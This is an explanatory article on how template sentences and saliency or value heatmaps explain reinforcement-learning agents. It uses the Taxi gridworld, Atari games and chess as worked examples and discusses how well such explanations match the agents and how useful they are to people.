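# Text templates and heatmaps as explanations of reinforcement-learning agents: how they are made and what the evidence shows

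## What is being explained, and the forms an explanation can take

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number (the reward) after each action, and adjusts itself to maximize the total reward. Research on explainable reinforcement learning aims to make agents' behaviour understandable, mainly to the engineers who debug them and the people who work alongside them.

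Most of the agents in this research play games or act in simple simulations. They are usually small neural networks that choose among a handful of actions, not language-model assistants. An agent that steers a taxi, for example, outputs only steering moves, so someone else has to build the explanation. Researchers most often explain an agent's single actions with natural language or a saliency map, according to *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022). Much of the language comes from templates, which are sentences with fixed wording and slots to fill. A saliency map is a picture that highlights the parts of the agent's input that most affect its choice.

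### The taxi game

Researchers still demonstrate explanations on a small game that Tom Dietterich introduced in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (2000). A taxi moves on a five-by-five grid, where four of the squares are named Red, Green, Yellow and Blue. The taxi has to pick up a passenger at one of these four squares and drop the passenger off at another. A few walls between squares force detours.

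The exact rules here come from *Taxi* in Gymnasium, an open-source library of test environments. A *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment. In this game it consists of the taxi's row and column, the passenger's location (one of four named squares, or inside the taxi) and the destination, which makes 25 × 5 × 4 = 500 states. The six *actions* are four moves, picking up and dropping off. The *reward* is −1 for an ordinary step, +20 for delivering the passenger and −10 for attempting an illegal pickup or drop-off.

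A *policy* is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. A *Q-value* is the total future reward the agent expects if it takes a given action now and follows its policy afterwards. In symbols, for policy π, state *s* and action *a*:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots \mid S_t = s, A_t = a\right]$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. The examples below set it to 1, so every reward counts in full. "Expects" refers to a number the agent computes. The *value* of a state is the same quantity without a prescribed first action.

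Suppose the taxi is in the third row from the top and the fourth column from the left. The passenger is waiting at Blue, two squares below, and wants to go to Green in the top right corner. The quickest plan is two moves south, a pick-up, five moves to Green and a drop-off. The first eight steps each give a reward of −1 and the last gives 20, so for a perfect player the Q-value of moving south is 12. Moving north, east or west has a Q-value of 10 because it adds two steps to the trip. An illegal pick-up or drop-off has a Q-value of 2. An agent that always takes the action with the highest Q-value goes south.

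With 500 states and six actions, the agent can keep its Q-values in a table of 3,000 numbers that anyone can look up. A game played from screen images has far too many states for a table, so the agent uses a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose adjustable numbers, the weights, change during training. Nobody can read the policy off those weights, even for the taxi game. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, trained a taxi network that takes in the four numbers of the state, passes them through layers of 500 and 2,000 units, and outputs six Q-values. It has just over a million weights, more than 300 times as many numbers as the table. Training does not assign a weight to "passenger" or to "wall", and each output depends on a great many weights at once. An engineer can run the network and watch it choose south, but cannot find a reason in the weights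 that a person would understand.

### One decision in three forms

To explain the taxi's move south, a designer might write a *template sentence*, such as "The taxi moves ___ because ___ and ___", and a set of predicates, which are yes-or-no statements about the state. A program then works out which predicates to put in the slots. The result might be "The taxi moves south because it is empty and the passenger is waiting directly below it."

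A *saliency map* starts from a score for each part of the input. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, calculated such scores for a taxi that is also moving south towards a passenger at Blue, with Green as the destination. The passenger's location contributed most to the choice, the taxi's two coordinates contributed similar amounts, and the destination had a small negative score. They suggest the destination's score is negative because an agent that knew the destination but not the passenger's location might head for the destination too early. A heatmap of the four inputs would show one bright cell, two dimmer ones and a faint one. If the agent saw the game as an image, the bright patch would ideally be over the passenger.

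A *value heatmap* covers places in the environment instead of parts of the input. It shows how much future reward the agent expects with the taxi on each square, while the passenger and the destination stay where they are. For a perfect player the numbers follow from the rules:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 9 (Green) |
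| Row 2 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 10 |
| Row 3 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 (taxi) | 11 |
| Row 4 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 13 | 12 |
| Row 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 14 (Blue) | 13 |

Replacing the numbers with shades of one colour turns the table into a heatmap. The brightest square is Blue, where the passenger is. The square immediately to its left is much darker, at 9, because a wall separates the two and the taxi would need five moves to get round it.

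### Content and presentation

These three explanations differ in content as well as format. The sentence gives conditions under which the taxi goes south. The saliency map ranks the inputs by influence but doesn't show how they affect the move, so a taxi that drove away from passengers could produce the same bright patch. The value heatmap doesn't rank the inputs, but a viewer can work out the move from it because the square below the taxi is worth 13 and the other three neighbours are worth 11. It also shows the effect of the wall, which the other two explanations leave out.

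An explanation's *content* is the information it gives about the agent, and its *presentation* is the form in which a person receives it, such as a sentence, a picture, a video or speech. Either can change while the other stays the same. "The passenger's location influenced this choice most, and the destination hardly at all" has the content of a saliency map and the presentation of a sentence. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) similarly notes that a designer can present the same SHAP values, a common kind of score for how much each input contributed to a model's output, as a bar chart, a table or a verbal summary. Rules can also be shown as pictures. PolicyExplainer, a visual interface built by Mishra, Soni and colleagues (*Why?*, 2021), shows the conditions for "move south" as a coloured line running through boxes, one for each relevant feature of the state. It also shows Q-values as a row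 of coloured tiles.

The reverse also happens and is easier to miss. Yau and colleagues drew heatmaps of the taxi's grid in which colour shows how strongly the agent expects to visit each square, without reference to reward. Early in a trip, the map shows the possible routes out and back overlapping; later it shows a single path to the goal. Q-values alone are not enough to recover such a map, because five equally short routes lead from Blue to Green and the value of Blue is 14 whichever route the taxi takes.

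Beechey and colleagues give a starker example from tic-tac-toe. An agent playing perfectly against a perfect opponent has to block a winning line. One heatmap of the board shows how much each square affects the result through the agent's move, and the opponent's two marks stand out. Another shows how much each square helps to predict the result, and it is blank because every game between perfect players ends in a draw. Both maps are correct and have the same layout, but they measure different things.

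Researchers on explainable AI in general have made this distinction before. *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* (2020) treats deriving an explanation and presenting it as separate jobs, ideally for different specialists, but notes that the two are often mixed up. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) groups twelve qualities of a good explanation under content, presentation and user. According to *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?* (2024), separating them is becoming more common, but most people in the field still treat an explanation system as a single unit.

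The distinction between an explanation's content and its form matters when interpreting experiments. Suppose one group of people gets template sentences, another gets saliency maps, and the first group understands the taxi better. The reason may be that sentences are easier to take in than pictures, or that a rule is more informative than a ranking of inputs and would have helped just as much if drawn as a diagram. To find out, the experimenters would have to present the same content in both forms.

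### Local and global explanations

A *local* explanation concerns one decision, and a *global* one concerns the agent's behaviour as a whole. The sentence and the saliency map above are local. The value heatmap is somewhat broader, since it covers 25 states at once, but covering every combination of passenger location and destination would take 20 such maps.

PolicyExplainer can also answer a question that is closer to global, "When is this action taken?" It finds the sets of conditions that lead to the action and shows the three that cover the most states. Another approach is a strategy summary, a short selection of video clips or states chosen to show how the agent generally behaves. Global explanations have to leave things out to stay short. Local explanations keep the detail of a single choice, but Milani and colleagues point out that they convey nothing about the agent's plans or subtasks.

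### Fidelity and usefulness

*Fidelity* is how well an explanation matches what the agent computes or what it does, and an explanation can match one without the other. To produce its rules, PolicyExplainer first trains a decision tree, a flowchart of simple tests, to imitate the agent. Mishra and colleagues report a fidelity of at least 99% for their trees. This is very good evidence about what the agent does, but weaker evidence about how it chooses its actions, because a network can arrive at the same action by a different computation.

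Usefulness to a person is different from fidelity. A printout of the taxi network's million weights would have perfect fidelity but help nobody. "The taxi moves south to avoid traffic" is easy to follow but false, because the game has no traffic. Milani and colleagues warn against explanations like this, which sound plausible and may raise people's trust in an agent without giving them any grounds for it.

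*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* distinguishes an explanation's "correctness", how well it matches the model, from its "coherence", how well it matches what people already believe, and recommends testing each separately. It also reports the objection that relying on user studies alone puts more accurate but stranger explanations at a disadvantage, because people tend to favour simple ones that fit their expectations. According to *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, many studies measure how an explanation affects its readers but overlook whether it is correct.

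### Measures of usefulness

Studies with human participants use *objective* measures, which record what people can do with an explanation, and *self-reported* measures, which record how they rate it. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) describes several objective measures, including three that recur in later sections.

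The most direct test is *predicting the next action*. Participants see a state, with or without an explanation, and choose what the agent will do. The main weakness is that the answer may be easy to guess. Most people who know the rules would send the taxi south without any help. Gyevnar and Towers recommend including a group that gets no explanation, so that researchers can see how well people do by guessing. The test also restricts what an explanation may contain, since a sentence beginning "The taxi moves south" gives away the answer.

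In *identifying the agent's goal*, participants pick from a list of candidate goals. For example, one taxi might have learned to deliver passengers quickly and another to stay away from the right-hand side of the grid. The drawback is that researchers have to write a separate reward function for each goal and train an agent on it.

Some researchers instead ask participants to describe in their own words how the agent works, and then grade the answers. This is meant to assess each participant's mental model, meaning their understanding of the agent. But the grade also depends on the marking scheme and on how well the participant writes.

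A *team score* is the result that a person and an agent achieve together, such as points in a shared game. It is the measure closest to practical use, but a team can score well without any explanation if the agent is strong or the player is skilled.

*Self-reported ratings* ask people how clear, satisfying or trustworthy they found an explanation, usually on a numbered scale. Gyevnar and Towers consider these opinions worth knowing because they may affect whether people adopt a system. But someone can rate an explanation highly and still be wrong about the agent.

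## How template sentences are produced

A template needs facts for its slots and a rule for choosing which facts to mention. The main designs date from 2008 to 2017, and the earliest ones explain planners, not trained agents. A planner starts from a *Markov decision process*, a full description of a task's states, actions, outcome probabilities and rewards, and computes the best policy from this. A reinforcement-learning agent has to find a policy by trial and error. Both end up with a policy and values, so the same templates can in principle serve for both. But some templates need the outcome probabilities, which many trained agents never learn.

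### Counting visits to rewarding states

Khan, Poupart and Black (2009), in *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes*, built their sentences on the fact that a value is a sum. Let λ(*s*) be the number of times the planner expects to reach state *s* if it follows its policy π from the current state *s*₀, with later visits counting for less when the discount factor is below 1. The value of the current state is the number of visits times the reward, added up over all states:

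$$V^{\pi}(s_0) = \sum_{s} \lambda(s)\, R(s, \pi(s))$$

States that bring the same reward can share one term. The taxi game has three rewards, so it has three terms. For the move south discussed earlier, the Q-value of 12 splits into 1 × 20 for the delivery, 8 × (−1) for the ordinary steps and 0 × (−10) for illegal attempts.

A *minimal sufficient explanation* is the smallest set of terms that proves the chosen action is best. The proof has to hold even if every visit that the explanation leaves out brought the lowest possible reward, *r*ₘᵢₙ. With *k* terms included, the condition is:

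$$V_{\text{MSE}} = \sum_{i \le k} \lambda_i r_i + \sum_{i > k} \lambda_i r_{\min} > Q(s_0, a) \quad \text{for every other action } a$$

The taxi's best alternative to moving south is worth 10. An explanation that mentions only the delivery reaches 20 + 8 × (−10) = −60, and one that mentions only the ordinary steps reaches −8 − 10 = −18, so both fall short of 10. Mentioning both gives 20 − 8 = 12, so the explanation must include both.

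The program then puts each term into one of three templates. If the action leads to a condition far more or far less often than every alternative, the sentence calls it the only action likely to do so. Khan and colleagues set "far more" at twice the next-highest count. If the action has the highest or lowest count by a smaller margin, or ties for it, the sentence ends "as high (or low) as any other action". Otherwise it gives the count alone. For the taxi, the output would look like this:

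- MoveSouth is likely to take you to Delivered = Yes about 1 time, which is as high as any other action.
- MoveSouth is likely to take you to OrdinaryStep = Yes about 8 times, which is as low as any other action.

Both sentences are true, but each is also true of a worse action. Moving north still leads to one delivery, and an illegal pick-up still leads to eight ordinary steps. Showing that south is better requires multiplying the counts by the rewards, which the templates leave out. The explanation is sufficient as a proof, but a reader who sees only the sentences can't check it.

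Khan and colleagues tried the method on two planners. One recommends courses to computer science students, using outcome probabilities estimated from the records of 14,000 undergraduates. The other prompts people with dementia through the steps of washing their hands, and its explanations are for their caregivers. Explanations of course recommendations needed one or two of four possible terms, and explanations of handwashing prompts needed between two and six of 19. They tended to be longer when the second-best action was nearly as good as the best. Although the course planner has over 117 million states, each explanation took about a second to compute, because the number of terms depends on the rewards and not on the number of states.

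The wording is deliberately generic, so the same three templates work for any task, with variable names filling the slots. A student reads that taking two particular courses will probably lead to "CoursesCompleted = 6, TermNumber = Final about 0.86 times". A caregiver reads that doing nothing leads to "prompt = NoPrompt about 12.71 times". The second figure is especially hard to interpret because it is discounted. With the discount factor of 0.95 used there, a condition that held at all 100 steps would count as only about 20. Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, object that such explanations can be long and don't suit people unfamiliar with expected reward.

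### One relevant variable, worded for three levels of operator

Elizalde, Sucar and colleagues, in *Integrating Probabilistic and Knowledge-Based Systems for Explanation Generation*, instead wrote explanations for a single workplace, a power plant. Their program trains operators on a simulator and, when a trainee departs from the planner's recommended action, explains what the trainee should have done. In the scenario, the water level in a tank called the drum becomes unstable, and the operator has to bring it under control with valves.

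At first, a human expert wrote all the explanations. Each was based on the single variable that the expert considered most important in the situation. One explanation, for example, was that the operator should close the feed-water valve because the plant is generating no power. To automate this, the program has to find the *relevant variable* itself. It changes one variable at a time while keeping the others fixed, records the difference between the highest and lowest resulting values, and selects the variable with the largest difference.

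In the taxi example, changing the passenger's location moves the state's value between 6 and 17. Changing the destination moves it between 10 and 17, the taxi's row between 10 and 14, and its column between 9 and 12. The passenger's location has the widest range, so it is the relevant variable. If two variables tie, the program picks the one whose changes would more often alter the best action.

The program's choice matched the expert's in all ten cases that Elizalde and colleagues checked. In *Policy Explanation in Factored Markov Decision Processes* (2008), Elizalde, Sucar and colleagues reported that the two also generally agreed in a larger comparison of 30 states. This is good evidence that the rule selects what an expert would mention, at least for a process with four variables.

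The explanation has three parts: the recommended action, a diagram of the plant with the relevant variable highlighted, and a text. The text comes from a *knowledge base*, a store of facts about the plant's actions, components and variables, arranged from general to specific. The program uses the action and the relevant variable to look up facts in it. For an advanced operator, the program gives a concise description of the feed-water valve. It adds facts about control valves for an intermediate operator, and facts about valves in general for a novice. All three versions are based on the same calculation, but the novice's has more content as well as different wording.

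### Beliefs and probabilities

Many machines can't fully observe their surroundings. A *partially observable* Markov decision process models this by adding observations, which depend on the true state but may be wrong. The planner keeps a *belief*, a probability for each possible state, and updates it after each observation.

Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams*, wrote templates for a simulated robot of this kind. It scouts buildings ahead of a human teammate and reports whether each is safe to enter without protective gear. The gear costs time, but going without it can be fatal. The robot has a camera, a microphone and a sensor for nuclear, biological and chemical (NBC) weapons. Each part of the mathematical model gets its own kind of sentence:

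| Part of the model | Example | Source of the content |
|---|---|---|
| Action | "I think the doctor's office is safe." | The recommendation with the highest expected reward |
| Belief | "I am 67% confident about this assessment." | The probability that the building is safe |
| Outcome | "There is a 33% probability that you will be injured" | The chance of injury in each possible state, weighted by the belief in that state |
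| Observation | "My NBC sensors have detected traces of dangerous chemicals." | The latest sensor reading |
| Sensor model | "My image processing will fail to detect armed gunmen 30% of the time." | The error rate the robot assumes for its camera |
| Reward | "The protective gear will slow you down a little." | The expected reward for each goal, with one wording for gains and another for losses |

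The accuracy of the percentages depends on the robot's model. If the model overestimates the camera's reliability, the confidence figure will be too high, even though the sentence reports the robot's calculation exactly. Wang and colleagues also note that probability and confidence are generally different concepts, and that they used one to approximate the other.

The choice of template determines what a teammate can learn. A confidence figure may help someone decide whether to put on the gear, but it doesn't reveal that the camera is broken. A list of sensor readings can reveal the fault, because the camera will detect no gunmen while the microphone picks up a hostile conversation. Both explanations are in plain sentences, so comparing them tests their content. But the designers must choose the kinds of sentence in advance. The method has no equivalent of the minimal sufficient explanation,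 and Sequeira and Gervasio criticize it because the agent can't identify which situations are most relevant.

### Conditions collected from logged behaviour

Hayes and Shah (2017), in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, describe a program that works from a record of what a robot or agent does, so people no longer have to supply a model of the task. It can therefore explain hand-written control code, a table of Q-values or a deep network in the same way. It answers three kinds of question: "When do you do this?", "Why didn't you do this?" and "What will you do in this situation?"

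The procedure has five steps:

1. The program runs the agent and logs each state together with the action the agent takes.
2. It translates every logged state into a list of true or false predicates.
3. It collects all the combinations of predicates in which the action in question occurs.
4. It shortens the resulting logical condition.
5. It puts the phrases for the remaining predicates into a template for the answer.

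Suppose the taxi also has a fuel gauge, and the designer chooses three predicates: the taxi is carrying a passenger, it is at the destination, and its fuel is low. With 1 for true and 0 for false, each state becomes a three-digit code. The code 110 means that the taxi has a passenger, is at the destination and has enough fuel. A long log of a competent taxi, leaving out visits to a filling station, would contain the following:

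| Code | Carrying a passenger | At the destination | Fuel low | Actions in the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | no | no | no | moves, pick up |
| 001 | no | no | yes | moves, pick up |
| 010 | no | yes | no | moves |
| 011 | no | yes | yes | moves |
| 100 | yes | no | no | moves |
| 101 | yes | no | yes | moves |
| 110 | yes | yes | no | drop off |
| 111 | yes | yes | yes | drop off |

"Drop off" occurs under 110 and 111. A literal answer would be "I drop off when I am carrying a passenger and I am at the destination and my fuel is not low, or when I am carrying a passenger and I am at the destination and my fuel is low." The fuel level makes no difference, so the program removes that condition with the *Quine-McCluskey algorithm*, a standard method for simplifying logical conditions.

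The algorithm finds two codes that differ in exactly one digit and merges them into one code with a dash in place of that digit. Here 110 and 111 become 11–. It repeats this with the merged codes until no more pairs can be merged, then picks the smallest set of merged codes that covers all the original ones. Here one code is left, and the answer to "When do you drop off?" is "I drop off when I am carrying a passenger and I am at the destination."

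The six codes for moving reduce to two merged codes, 0–– and –0–. The first covers every state in which the agent is not carrying a passenger, and the second covers every state in which it is not at the destination. The answer joins them with "or": "I move when I am not carrying a passenger, or when I am not at the destination."

To answer "Why didn't you drop off?", the program compares the current situation with nearby ones in which the taxi does drop off. If the current code is 100, the nearest match is 110, which differs in the second digit, so the program answers "I didn't drop off because I am not at the destination." To answer "What will you do when your fuel is low?", the program finds the logged states that fit the description (001, 011, 101 and 111) and looks up their actions. It answers that the taxi will drop off if it is carrying a passenger and is at the destination, and will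 otherwise move or pick up.

All these sentences are global, since each covers every logged state that fits a condition, but they depend on what was logged. If the taxi had never arrived with low fuel, 111 would be missing from the log, and a strict program would keep "and my fuel is not low" in the answer. A program that treats unseen combinations as irrelevant would give the shorter sentence, but that sentence would also cover a situation in which the taxi was never observed.

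### Where the shortened conditions fail

Each added predicate doubles the number of combinations, so *n* predicates give 2ⁿ combinations. Three predicates give 8, ten give 1,024 and twenty give more than a million. Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, identify this exponential growth in computation as the obstacle to using the algorithm with large sets of predicates.

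If the set is small, an action may occur under every combination, in which case all the digits turn into dashes and no condition remains. Suppose the designer had chosen only "my fuel is low", "the destination is Green" and "I am in the top row". The taxi would eventually move south under all eight combinations, so the program would have nothing to put after "I move south when". Terra and colleagues met this failure with two standard test tasks: CartPole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and MountainCar, in which it drives a weak car up a hill. They gave each measurement one predicate, "high" or "low", which makes only 16 combinations for CartPole's four measurements and 4 for MountainCar's two. Every combination occurred, and Hayes and Shah's method produced no explanation for either task.

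More measurements don't solve the problem, because the conditions may not merge. If an action occurs under 001, 010, 100 and 111, no two codes differ in exactly one digit, so the answer is four full descriptions joined by "or". In the worst case, ten predicates produce 512 descriptions of ten statements each. Real tasks are less extreme, but Terra and colleagues still obtained an average of about 57 conditions for LunarLander, in which the agent lands a small spacecraft using eight measurements. Mishra and colleagues had warned that giving people every condition for an action might overwhelm them. Terra and colleagues' redesign groups similar states and keeps the frequent conditions.

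A short answer can also be uninformative. In the taxi log, north, south, east and west all occur under the same six codes, so the program gives the same condition for all four moves. The answer for picking up is "when I am not carrying a passenger and I am not at the destination", which is true of every pick-up but also of a great many moves. The log shows only that the condition held whenever the agent took the action. Terra and colleagues note that people may assume the reverse, that the agent takes the action whenever the condition holds.

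### What has to be written by hand

The answer about pick-ups is useless because the designer didn't include the predicate "the passenger is waiting here". More logging or simplification can't add it to the sentence, because the program only combines the predicates it has.

For each new task in Hayes and Shah's method, somebody has to choose the predicates, write code that tests whether each one holds, supply phrases for the true and false cases, and name the actions in words. This is quick for the taxi, since the state already consists of readable facts. It is much harder when the agent plays from screen images, because the code must first recognize the passenger in the pixels. Mishra and colleagues, whose visual explanations also rely on readable features, left such games out and described learning those features from pixels as an open problem.

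Many predicates also need a threshold. "My fuel is low" could mean below a half or below a tenth, and the choice affects which states merge. Software can set thresholds from the log, but Terra and colleagues warn that the result may conflict with an expert's definition. A telecom engineer might call a signal's quality high above 13 decibels, while a threshold of 10 decibels separates the agent's actions better. A sentence based on the lower threshold would describe the agent more accurately but mislead the engineer about what "high" means.

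The other designs require different kinds of manual work. Wang and colleagues can use their sentence formats for any partially observable task, but they had to write separate wording for each action, each observation, and the good and bad outcomes of each goal. Elizalde and colleagues need a plant diagram and a knowledge base. Sequeira and Gervasio consider this the method's main drawback because the facts have to come from manuals or experts. The resulting text about valves can't be reused for an unrelated task, such as driving a taxi.

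Khan and colleagues avoid most of that work because their templates take the names directly from the planner's variables. The resulting sentences are stiff, and most students in their study found human advisers' explanations easier to understand. Khan and colleagues concluded that task-specific information would make people more willing to accept the explanations but would require extra work from the designer.

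This trade-off makes templates hard to reuse. A research group that moves from taxis to spacecraft can keep the simplification algorithm but has to replace almost everything a reader sees. Two groups explaining the same agent may also choose different predicates and produce different but accurate sentences. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026), which extracts logical rules from agents in small grid games, still relies on predicates fixed by hand for directions, adjacent squares and navigation. Its method determines how to combine them but "cannot invent a predicate the vocabulary lacks". The paper proposes letting a large language model draft the predicates and rules, and keeping only drafts that improve the agent's reward.

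Free-text *rationales* use neither slots nor predicates. Researchers collect people's explanations of particular actions and train a second program to produce similar text for the agent's actions. The sentences can be more varied and natural than a template allows, but the program learns what a person would plausibly say in that situation and does not consult the agent's policy. It might therefore produce "I moved south to reach the passenger" for a move the agent made for some other reason. Milani and colleagues find template sentences generally clearer, though more rigid. When a template is filled from a log, anyone with the log can also check whether its condition held.

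## How heatmaps are computed

Unlike a template sentence, which can only mention things that somebody has named in advance, a heatmap needs only a number for each place in a picture. Designers can therefore make one for an agent that plays from raw screen images. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) lists four families of saliency map: gradient, perturbation, object and attention maps.

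Most of the examples come from Atari video games, which are standard tests. The agent's network takes in the screen and outputs a Q-value for each action. Some agents instead have an *actor*, which outputs a score for each action, and a *critic*, which estimates the value of the state. A heatmap can explain any one of these outputs.

### Gradient maps

A gradient is the rate at which an output changes when an input changes slightly. If brightening a pixel by 0.01 raises a Q-value by 0.005, the gradient for that pixel is 0.5. For the current input *s*₀ and an action *a*, the gradients of all the pixels are:

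$$w = \left.\frac{\partial Q(s,a)}{\partial s}\right|_{s=s_0}$$

A gradient map, or Jacobian map, colours each pixel by the size of its gradient, usually ignoring the sign. It takes little compute, because one backward pass through the network gives the gradient for every pixel.

Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, drew such maps for a network that estimates two quantities separately. One is the value of the state, *V*(*s*). The other is the *advantage* of each action, *A*(*s*,*a*) = *Q*(*s*,*a*) − *V*(*s*). In the taxi example the state's value is 12, so moving south has an advantage of 0 and moving north has an advantage of −2. The two maps show:

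$$\left|\nabla_s V(s)\right| \quad \text{and} \quad \left|\nabla_s A(s,a^*)\right|, \quad \text{where } a^* \text{ is the action with the highest advantage}$$

In the racing game Enduro, the value map highlighted the score display and the horizon, where new cars appear. The advantage map highlighted little on an open road but much more when a car was directly ahead.

Gradients describe only the effect of tiny changes to an image, so they can't show the effect of removing a car from the road. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, add that following a gradient tends to lead to images the game would never show, which they think is why the maps are hard to read. Gradient methods also need access to the network's internals, and they fail for programs that aren't fully differentiable, such as the chess engine Stockfish.

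### Perturbation maps

Greydanus and colleagues change the image by a visible amount instead. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Blur a small patch of the current frame.
2. Run the network again on the altered frame.
3. Take half the squared change in the output as the score for that patch.
4. Move to the next patch and repeat.

The blur mixes the frame *I* with a blurred copy of it, *A*(*I*). The mask *M* is strongest at the chosen point (*i*, *j*) and fades to zero around it, and ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel:

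$$I' = I \odot (1 - M(i,j)) + A(I) \odot M(i,j)$$

The scores for the actor and the critic are:

$$S_{\pi}(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left\lVert \pi_u(I) - \pi_u(I') \right\rVert^2 \qquad S_V(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(V(I) - V(I')\right)^2$$

π*ᵤ* stands for the actor's raw action scores, before the network turns them into probabilities. If a blur moves three of these scores from (2, 1, 0) to (1, 1, 2), the patch gets ½ × (1 + 0 + 4) = 2.5.

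The frames measure 80 by 80 pixels, and Greydanus and colleagues blur around every fifth pixel in each direction. That takes 256 reruns per frame instead of 6,400. They then enlarge the result to full size and lay it over the game, with the actor's map in blue and the critic's in red.

One method blurs part of the latest frame. Covering that part with a plain grey square would add edges and colour that the network may react to, whereas blurring the ball in Pong, for example, only makes its position less certain. Because the method changes only the latest frame, the heatmap leaves out whatever the network remembers from earlier ones.

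Squaring also removes the sign of each score change, so a bright patch may have raised or lowered the chosen action's score. A patch can also be bright without affecting the policy. If a blur raises all three scores by 1, from (2, 1, 0) to (3, 2, 1), the action probabilities stay the same, but the patch still gets a value of 1.5.

### Object maps

Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, hide whole objects. Their program finds the objects by template matching, which here has nothing to do with sentences: it slides a sample picture of, say, a ghost across the screen and looks for close matches. It then paints over one object with the background colour, which gives an altered state *s*ₒ, and computes:

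$$w = Q(s,a) - Q(s_o,a)$$

If hiding the taxi's passenger lowers the Q-value of moving south from 12 to 7, the passenger's score is +5. A ghost that threatens Ms. Pac-Man would usually get a negative score, because hiding the ghost raises the Q-value. Iyer and colleagues call objects with positive scores "good" and those with negative scores "bad", a useful distinction that is lost if the change is squared.

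The amount of computation grows with the number of objects, which is usually small. But somebody has to supply the sample pictures, much as somebody has to write the predicates for a template sentence, and an object without a sample picture can't appear on the map.

### SARFA

*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) argues that the perturbation and object formulas often highlight things that have little to do with the chosen action. In its chess example, Stockfish plays White and moves a bishop to trap Black's rook and queen. White's own queen plays no part in the trap, but removing it would lower the Q-value of the bishop move because White is worse off without a queen whatever it plays. A plain Q-value difference therefore marks the queen as important. One of Black's pawns also has no bearing on the trap, but removing it makes another bishop move better, so a formula that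 adds up changes across all actions highlights the pawn.

Their method, Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution (SARFA), gives a low score in both cases. It starts with a *softmax*, which turns Q-values into positive numbers that add up to 1. For the chosen action *â*:

$$P(s,\hat{a}) = \frac{e^{Q(s,\hat{a})}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}} \qquad \Delta p = P(s,\hat{a}) - P(s',\hat{a})$$

The altered state is *s*′, and Δ*p* is the drop in the chosen action's probability. Puri and colleagues call what Δ*p* measures *specificity*. A change that affects all actions equally does not change their probabilities, so Δ*p* is zero.

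The other aspect, *relevance*, concerns the actions the agent did not choose. SARFA applies a separate softmax to these, which gives the distribution *P*ᵣₑₘ, and measures how much it changes with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. This is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart:

$$D_{KL} = \sum_{a \neq \hat{a}} P_{\text{rem}}(s',a)\,\ln\frac{P_{\text{rem}}(s',a)}{P_{\text{rem}}(s,a)} \qquad K = \frac{1}{1 + D_{KL}}$$

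*K* is 1 if the other actions keep their relative standing and approaches 0 if they change a lot. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two terms:

$$S = \frac{2K\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}$$

A harmonic mean is low if either term is low. For 1 and 0.1 it is 0.18, whereas the ordinary average is 0.55. Puri and colleagues also tried the average, the geometric mean and the minimum. The harmonic mean best matched the pieces that chess experts had marked as important in 100 puzzles. This is evidence that the heatmaps agree with people, but not that they accurately reflect how the engine chooses moves.

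#### An example with three actions

In the earlier taxi example, moving south has a Q-value of 12, moving north has 10 and an illegal pick-up has 2. A softmax over these three actions gives south a probability of 0.88. The table compares three possible effects of hiding part of the screen. Its half squared change is calculated from the Q-values, which stand in for the actor's scores.

| Effect of hiding part of the screen | New Q-values (south, north, pick-up) | Half squared change | Drop in south's Q-value | Δ*p* | *K* | SARFA score |
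|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three fall by 4 | 8, 6, −2 | 24 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Only south falls by 4 | 8, 10, 2 | 8 | 4 | 0.76 | 1 | 0.86 |
| Only pick-up rises, by 12 | 12, 10, 14 | 72 | 0 | 0.76 | 0.114 | 0.20 |

If all the Q-values fall by 4, the gaps between them stay the same, so SARFA gives zero. If only south's Q-value falls by 4, south's probability drops from 0.88 to 0.12 and the other two actions keep their relative probabilities, so the SARFA score is 2 × 1 × 0.76 / (1 + 0.76) = 0.86. The plain difference is 4 in both cases.

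A blur might raise the probability of pick-up by making the taxi and the passenger seem to share a square. South loses as much probability as before, but pick-up becomes far more likely than north. The divergence is 7.77, which lowers *K* to 0.114 and the score to 0.20. Whether such a low score is desirable depends on the purpose, since an engineer might well want to know that the hidden pixels had kept the agent from attempting an illegal pick-up.

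The half squared change ranks the three effects in almost the opposite order. The rise in pick-up scores highest and the fall in south scores lowest. All these scores come from the same network and the same edits to the screen.

SARFA's ranking also depends on the units of reward. Suppose the designer divides every reward by 100. The agent's best action stays the same in each case, but the softmax now gives all three actions nearly equal probabilities. The fall in south scores 0.018 and the rise in pick-up scores 0.026, which reverses their order. Gaps this small occur in practice. In the game Seaquest, Wang, Schaul and colleagues found an average gap of about 0.04 between the values of the best and second-best actions, while state values averaged about 15.

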